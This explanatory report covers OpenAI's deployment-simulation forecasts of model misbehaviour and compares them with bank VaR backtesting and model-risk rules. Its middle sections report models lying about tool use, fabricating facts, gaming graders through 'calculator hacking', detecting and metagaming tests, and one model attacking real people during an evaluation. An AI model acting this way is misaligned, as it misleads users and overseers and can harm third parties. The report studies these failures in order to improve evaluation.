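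2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble production.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. They freeze these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, staff apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

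The pharmacy from earlier sections could do this before replacing version 3.1 of its chatbot with version 3.2. It would run the new version on last month's customer questions, have a pharmacist mark the answers, and record the expected rate of wrong doses. This resembles a silent run, but uses stored inputs instead of live ones.

The forecast is still modelled assurance, because people may ask a new model different things. Only the fifth step measures the claim in use. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses anything that develops later in the conversation, although the team found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

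### Which conversations the study covers

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background when it isn't. OpenAI measured the actual rates over two weeks in March, so the comparison does not cover the model's later behaviour.

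The data exclude much of the traffic to OpenAI's models. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. It also left out the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, so if the pharmacy's chatbot ran on GPT-5.4, none of its conversations would be in the data. People may choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations that matter most for some categories.

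### Predicting which problems would grow

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. The simulation and the hard prompts have nine kinds of content in common, which gives 27 changes to predict across three successive releases. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts.

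Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the study counts as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7, a smaller gap than in the headline figures. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the hard prompts 16.

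The 92% figure also covers only cases in which a large change did happen, and a developer cannot identify those cases before release. At that stage, the developer needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them. The simulation was less reliable about the size of changes. It predicted that unsafe content about self-harm would fall by about 80% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the actual fall was about 10%.

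Most of this evidence is retrospective. The team produced the predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had been in use, and froze only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before any member had seen the outcome. GPT-5.4 accounts for four of the 13 large changes. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the hard prompts predicted two correctly.

### Predicting the rates themselves

Forecasting an exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The GPT-5.4 forecasts include some close matches and some bad misses, here in cases per 100,000 replies:

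| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

With the forecast in the first row, OpenAI would have known that lying about tools was about to triple. But anyone relying on the forecast in the last row would have concluded that calculator hacking had almost disappeared, when it was also about to triple. Eight of the 11 forecasts about content were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety estimate.

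The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but this is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

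Reusing the old rates was therefore the hardest competitor, and the team had registered a test against it. The test scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count. Let *p* be the simulation's forecast, *b* the previous model's rate and *q* the rate measured after release. For rare events, the difference between the two scores is close to

*q* × ln(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*,

where a positive number means that the simulation did worse. For calculator hacking, in cases per 100,000, this comes to

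35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0 ≈ 56.

The team averaged the differences over all 20 behaviours. To test whether chance could explain the average, it reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination, about a million, and counted how many gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation. About 66% did (*p* = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better than an assumption of no change.

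The test doesn't establish that the simulation is worse, either. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and three common behaviours almost entirely decided the total. The simulation lost about 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on lying about tools. Extremist content rose fivefold, but the simulation's better forecast for it earned little more than one point. If OpenAI cares more about rare and serious content than about common faults, this test gives the common faults too much weight.

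The assumption of no change is also weak as a safety tool because it can never warn of anything. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This suggests using the simulation to flag large changes and the old rate as the best guess otherwise, though nobody has tested the combination on a new release.

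### When the team froze its forecasts

Freezing a forecast prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the result. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, several weeks after release. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. OpenAI's announcement describes the forecasts as pre-registered and doesn't mention the update.

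After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing itself with. It had made an error in calculating the estimates from hard prompts. It had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The paper shows the results at each stage:

| Stage | *p* against no change | *p* against hard prompts |
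|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, with the mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A *p* below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. OpenAI could have used only the forecasts in the first row when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and these did not significantly beat either alternative. The comparison with hard prompts in the last row is only just significant, and the paper warns against treating it as confirmatory because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

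The updated forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, provided nobody saw the results, but they don't show a company forecasting correctly before a release. The team deserves credit for disclosing all this, especially as correcting the second mistake removed much of the method's apparent advantage. The registration covers the accuracy of the forecasts, and the study doesn't give a misbehaviour rate at which OpenAI would have held the model back.

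### An unrealistic environment or different conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from production, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. That gives three rates for each behaviour:

- *A*, simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- *B*, simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations
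- *C*, measured in production.

*A* and *B* differ only in the conversations, and *B* and *C* only in the environment. The total error is the product of the two parts:

*C*/*A* = (*C*/*B*) × (*B*/*A*).

If the environment had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The error from the environment and the remaining error can also be in opposite directions, and a forecast may then look accurate because they cancel.

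Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the error was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves customers, which they have since fixed. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix such a difference even though they can't control what users ask. Before a release, a developer can check for this kind of error by having the current model answer its own past conversations again and comparing the results with the rates already measured in production.

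The smaller error, caused by changes in conversations, may grow in later releases. All four models belong to one series and people used them in similar ways, but a release with major new tools could attract requests that the old conversations don't contain. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during a release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

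### Models as graders

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, both in the simulation and in production, and no person read the 1.3 million conversations to count the misbehaviour. The study's "measured" rates are therefore how often one OpenAI model judged that another had misbehaved. The team reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, and accepts that they may be imperfect.

Using the same grader for simulated and production replies makes the comparison consistent, but it can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 8 per 100,000 in production, so the forecast is off by a factor of four. If the grader wrongly flags another 10 harmless replies per 100,000 in each setting, the recorded rates are 12 and 18, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.5. Several rates in the study are below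 10 per 100,000, so even a very low false positive rate would matter. Having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged replies would show how large this effect is.

Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model had grounds to think it false. If a future model writes down less of its reasoning, the recorded rate could fall even if the model misleads users just as often.

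### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to repeat this work. This is an example of the audit gap between the evidence needed to check a claim and the evidence outside evaluators can see. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

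OpenAI had five of its newer models write a fresh final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. These errors are smaller than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and about two-thirds contained no more than two user messages. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat test, at a rate similar to that in production.

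A threefold error is too large for many purposes, such as checking a company's claim to have halved a problem. An estimate of 30 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with anything from 10 to 90. An outsider could still use the same data to detect a claim that was wrong by a factor of 20. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

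WildChat did much worse on six behaviours connected with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. These behaviours include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That number is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across eight kinds of misconduct, including these six, so the two figures can't be ordinary averages on the same scale. WildChat also did significantly worse on the six by a separate statistical score, so the evidence that it did worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse.

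Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where grading requires knowing what the model was unsure about, the error roughly tripled.

The public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Everyday faults may predict dangerous ones, or they may largely determine Petri's overall scores, and the researchers leave both explanations open. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but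 it was also an OpenAI model.

An outside group with access to the model can therefore make rough estimates for ordinary chat without OpenAI's permission. But it knows how rough they are only because OpenAI compared them with private data. Nobody has published the same check for another developer's models, and WildChat may work best for OpenAI's models because it was collected from their users.

Outside evaluators can also work inside the company, but neither of two pilots with OpenAI would, as announced, let an outsider repeat the comparison between forecast and production. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, to some of OpenAI's models, their raw reasoning and the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves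 the staff, can request redactions and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally. The listed access includes transcripts from training and tests but doesn't mention customers' conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer pilot, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI and will also examine models in internal use.

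### Rare and severe harms

Random sampling misses rare problems. OpenAI says its experiments are limited to problems that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. In a service handling 100 million conversations daily, it would occur about ten times a day.

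The same limit applies to the finding that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misbehaviour. The team assumed that its audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 production conversations. A fault that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. Rarer faults could have gone unnoticed. The only evidence that the audit detects new faults is one example, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was unusually common and which the team already knew about when it tested the audit.

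OpenAI could estimate rare failures on a risky subject more precisely, from the same number of replies, by sampling more conversations about that subject. For example, it could include conversations about toxic chemicals 50 times as often as they occur, then count each failure in them as one-fiftieth of a case. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of correction but haven't tried it. This method can't reveal a danger that arises only in situations absent from the old conversations, so developers still need people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

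### Long tasks with tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

To address this, the team had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded coding tasks by OpenAI employees and gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the imitator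 had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence of realism, at least as measured by a GPT-5.4-based judge, and the misbehaviour rates in simulated GPT-5.4 tasks were also close to the real ones. But the tasks came only from employees, and only from cases where OpenAI had the complete code. The team forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare that forecast with what happened, so the fifth step is missing for agents.

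After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the observed failures. It concluded that a useful test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. Deployment simulation takes its mix of tasks from real records, but it is an open question whether it can reproduce a fault that builds up over days of work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

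### Models that suspect a test

Real conversations should give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. To check this for GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked the model to classify each record as a test or real use. They also searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or score it.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Production | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
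|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies the record as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The simulation is far closer to production than any ordinary test. Ordinary tests were easy to recognise from features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

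Equal percentages don't prove that a model cannot distinguish simulated from real conversations, since it could be flagging different features in each. The check also used GPT-5.2 to reply in conversations where GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. In an actual forecast, a new model responds to conversations containing its predecessor's replies, and a more capable model might detect the difference.

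Newer models seem more suspicious that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discusses its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The figure comes from a single test, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use. If the model raised the possibility almost as often with real customers, its suspicion would be a weak sign that a test was under way.

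Suspicion of being tested also matters only if it changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 for giving little indication of whether such suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

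The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so tests of this kind would make an agent look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

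A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author describes the work, which took a couple of days and covers one task, as tentative. The finding may not contradict the OpenAI result, because the added line also gives models a hint about what the benchmark measures.

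A model can also wrongly believe it is being tested. During a July 2026 evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

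## Banks: risk models checked daily against losses

OpenAI compared its frozen forecasts for GPT-5.4 with production once, and no penalty depended on the result. Large banks that use their own risk models compare forecasts with results every trading day. They forecast how much their trading could lose by the next day, then record what it gained or lost. If a bank's losses exceed the forecast too often, it has to hold more capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

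Banks estimate how much they could lose in trading with a figure called value at risk, or VaR. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means that, by the model's estimate, the bank will lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. The bank calculates VaR from its current holdings and past price movements, so it is modelled assurance. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception, and the number of exceptions is measured assurance about the same risk.

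### The Basel backtest

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need for trading. The required capital was roughly the bank's VaR multiplied by 3, which gave banks a reason to report a low VaR. The committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) counters this by linking the multiplier to backtesting results. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions, or 1% of 250 days.

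| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

The increases should roughly make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that VaR covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4.

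In the yellow zone, the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bank has to start improving the model immediately. If the model has severe basic faults, supervisors can consider forbidding its use for calculating capital.

A bank has to decide which measure of profit to compare with VaR. VaR is calculated as if the bank's holdings stay the same until the next day, but actual profit also includes fees and the results of trading during the day. Steady fee income can hide losses that the model should have predicted, while a bad trade during the day can cause an exception that doesn't reflect a flaw in the model. The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if their holdings had not changed.

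### Two kinds of error

Any test of this type can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm about a correct model, which statisticians call a type 1 error, or pass a faulty one, a type 2 error. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each. If each day has the same probability *p* of an exception, independently of the other days, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

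C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 1%, and the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions add up to

8.1% + 20.5% + 25.7% + 21.5% + 13.4% = 89.2%.

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. Among 40 banks with correct models, about four would be in the yellow zone by chance. For a model with only 97% coverage, *p* is 3%, and the same sum gives a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone.

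| Share of days VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose VaR covers losses on 97% of days would have to raise it by nearly 25% to reach the 99% standard, assuming normally distributed results.

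Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of correct models would fall outside the green zone, but 37.5% of models with 97% coverage would remain in it. The Committee chose three zones over a single pass mark because six exceptions are a reason to ask questions, while 12 are very hard to explain by bad luck.

More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a correct model would average 10 exceptions and a model with 97% coverage would average 30. A threshold of 18 would keep both error rates below 2%. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then both the bank's model and the markets may have changed. Waymo has the same difficulty with crash data.

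The table also makes it possible to check whether the penalty gives banks a reason to improve their models. Suppose supervisors apply every increase and daily results are normal. Averaged over all possible counts, the multiplier is 3.05 for a correct model and 3.63 for a model with 97% coverage. But the faulty model's VaR is only 0.81 times the correct one, so its capital requirement is proportional to

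3.63 × 0.81 ≈ 2.94.

The bank with the faulty model would hold about 4% less capital than with a correct one, so the penalty roughly cancels the gain from underestimating risk but does little to punish the bank beyond that. *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) similarly concludes that the penalties appear too small to make banks choose the most reliable models. A bank may worry more about losing permission to use its model.

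### What happened in the financial crisis

During the financial crisis, backtests showed far more exceptions than the banks' models predicted. UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, whereas a correct model would have averaged about 0.6. Credit Suisse had seven and announced that it would revise its models to assume that prices of different assets move together more closely. Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses". The consultancy McKinsey reports that many banks had more than 30 exceptions in 2007 and 2008, whereas three to five would have been normal.

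An exception count is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage the bank claimed. Goldman Sachs reported five exceptions that quarter, but it used a 95% VaR. A correct 95% model averages about three exceptions a quarter, so five is unremarkable.

UBS's 16 exceptions were its first since 1998. This may look like a good record that suddenly ended, but it suggests that the model had been wrong all along. The eight years from 1999 to 2006 contain about 2,000 trading days. If each day had an independent 1% chance of an exception, the probability of having none in that time would be

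0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002, or about 2 in a billion.

UBS's VaR was therefore far too high in ordinary times and far too low when the crisis came. Zero exceptions count as green, so the zones gave supervisors no reason to question the VaR.

Other banks had similar results to UBS. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily VaR of five large US banks with their trading revenue. The banks' VaR was highly conservative before the crisis, but during the crisis exceptions were too frequent and came in clusters. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated VaR from each bank's revenues with GARCH, a type of model that raises its forecast of volatility soon after large price movements. This produced fewer exceptions in the crisis and no clusters, so existing methods could have produced better forecasts. A later version that includes the years after the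 crisis, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the banks' VaR had become too conservative again.

The calculation behind the zones assumes that days are independent, so clustering undermines it. *Panel Discussion* raised this problem in 1996, when the rules were new. For example, a model could have no exceptions for nine years and 25 in the tenth. It would have covered exactly 99% of the decade's 2,500 days, as intended, with nine green years followed by a red one. But the bank would have had no warning before the bad year, and its capital requirement would rise only after many of the losses.

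The count also does not measure how large the losses are. A bank with a VaR of $10 million enters the yellow zone if it loses $11 million on each of five days, but stays in the green zone if it loses $500 million on one day and nothing on the others. The Basel Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above VaR, but only as an additional consideration when deciding how to treat a bank.

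Some of the largest losses in the crisis came from risks that VaR hardly covered. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007 alone, according to the risk management scholar Jorion. IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that VaR assumed a bank could sell its holdings within a set period, but in the crisis banks could not sell some assets in that time. The rules also failed to capture the credit risk (the risk that borrowers would not pay) of assets that banks held for trading.

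*Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, concludes from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail or get into difficulty. This is a fair warning against using the counts this way, but a weak objection to the backtest. VaR estimates only daily trading losses, and a bank can also fail because of its loans or because it runs out of cash.

### How the rules changed

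Regulators responded in 2009 with a package known as Basel II.5. It required banks to calculate a second VaR as if markets were in a period of severe stress, and to hold capital against defaults and downgrades among the securities they trade. The stressed VaR doesn't fall when markets are quiet, so it helps with the problem of calm years.

Later Basel standards base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall rises if the worst losses become larger. But it is harder to check, because the check depends on the size of a few rare losses. The standards therefore still use VaR exceptions for backtesting, and now also count them for individual trading desks. The Basel Committee lists its 1996 paper as superseded, but the later standards still count exceptions and raise capital requirements in response.

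Supervisors have not always enforced the capital penalty for exceptions. The market turmoil of March 2020 caused exceptions at both UBS and Credit Suisse, and finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reports that Credit Suisse got relief from the effect on its capital. There is a good argument for such relief, since a single event like a pandemic can cause many exceptions, and higher requirements could make banks cut back during a crisis. But if banks expect relief whenever markets are turbulent, the penalty will have less influence on how they build their models. The rule still applies in calmer times. *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4* reports that UBS had its fourth exception of 2021 in the last quarter, one short of the number that triggers a higher multiplier under Swiss rules.

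### US guidance for other bank models

Banks also use models to decide who gets a loan, detect money laundering and value assets. US supervisors published guidance on such models in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, divides validation into three parts.

- **Conceptual soundness:** experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
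- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, clients or markets change.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. To assess conceptual soundness, experts would ask why the borrowers' income and debts should predict default, and whether the past loans in the data resemble the new ones. For outcomes analysis, the bank would wait a year and check whether about 200 had defaulted. Meanwhile, the bank might find through monitoring that more applicants were self-employed, which could make the forecast less reliable.

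The guidance counts tests during development as a form of outcomes analysis, so outcomes analysis is not always measured assurance. The bank sets its own performance thresholds. If a model misses one, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it, but there is no automatic penalty like the one for VaR. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

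The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. It is sound practice for the bank to monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model had no comparable guidance.

### The 2026 revision and AI

The new guidance is shorter and less specific than the 2011 version, and it defines "model" more narrowly. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that supervisors had applied the old version more prescriptively than intended, especially to small banks. The regulators expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

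A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI means agents such as Claude Code. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that discusses loans with customers. Under the footnote, banks should use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything outside the scope.

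In her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies such as AI may need a different approach (Bowman, 2026). She expects other risk-management practices to support banks' adoption of generative and agentic AI while encouraging innovation.

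The banking industry welcomed the change. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), the head of the American Bankers Association says the old guidance created uncertainty about AI and made it harder for banks to innovate. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the 2011 framework did not fit large language models but criticises regulators for removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and monitor these systems. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction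 from the banking regulators.

"Rapidly evolving" is a good reason not to prescribe how banks should examine a model's design, since a method written for this year's models may not suit next year's, but it is a weaker reason to leave out outcomes analysis. The Basel backtest works without any knowledge of how a model produces its VaR, and a rapidly changing model needs frequent checks against outcomes more than a stable one does. Outcomes analysis is difficult for some uses of generative AI, such as chatbots, whose answers often have no clear outcome to compare them with. But a bank that uses a language model to flag fraudulent payments will eventually learn, for many of the flagged payments, whether they were fraudulent.

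In April the regulators also announced that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the request was expected "in the near future". In July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework concerns the AI that banks already use. A recent executive order introduced the term "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest.

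Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which the Basel count missed. Banks may also adapt validation to systems that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier continuously updates. The wording is "may" throughout, and the framework sets no enforceable standards. The consequences for a US bank whose AI agent makes too many mistakes therefore depend on an examiner's judgement, whereas a fixed formula can raise the bank's capital requirement if it underestimates its trading losses.

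### What AI developers could copy

The Basel backtest needs a numerical claim, frequent outcomes and a consequence fixed in advance, and many AI systems could have all three. The online pharmacy, for example, claims that its chatbot gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing answers. If a pharmacist checked 2,500 randomly chosen answers, a chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would average 2.5 wrong doses, which is also the average number of exceptions for a correct VaR model in a year. The Basel zones would work almost unchanged. That chatbot would have an 11% chance of five or more errors, and one with three times the error rate would have a 13% chance of four or fewer. The pharmacy could decide beforehand that if the check found ten errors, a pharmacist would approve every answer until the supplier had fixed the problem.

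AI systems often lack a fast and unambiguous outcome to check predictions against. A bank knows its profit or loss in dollars by the next day, and would calculate it even if there were no backtest. The pharmacy would have to pay a pharmacist to mark each answer, and an employer may wait months to learn whether a new employee is any good. People could also disagree about what the outcome was for Amsterdam's welfare model and Epic's sepsis model.

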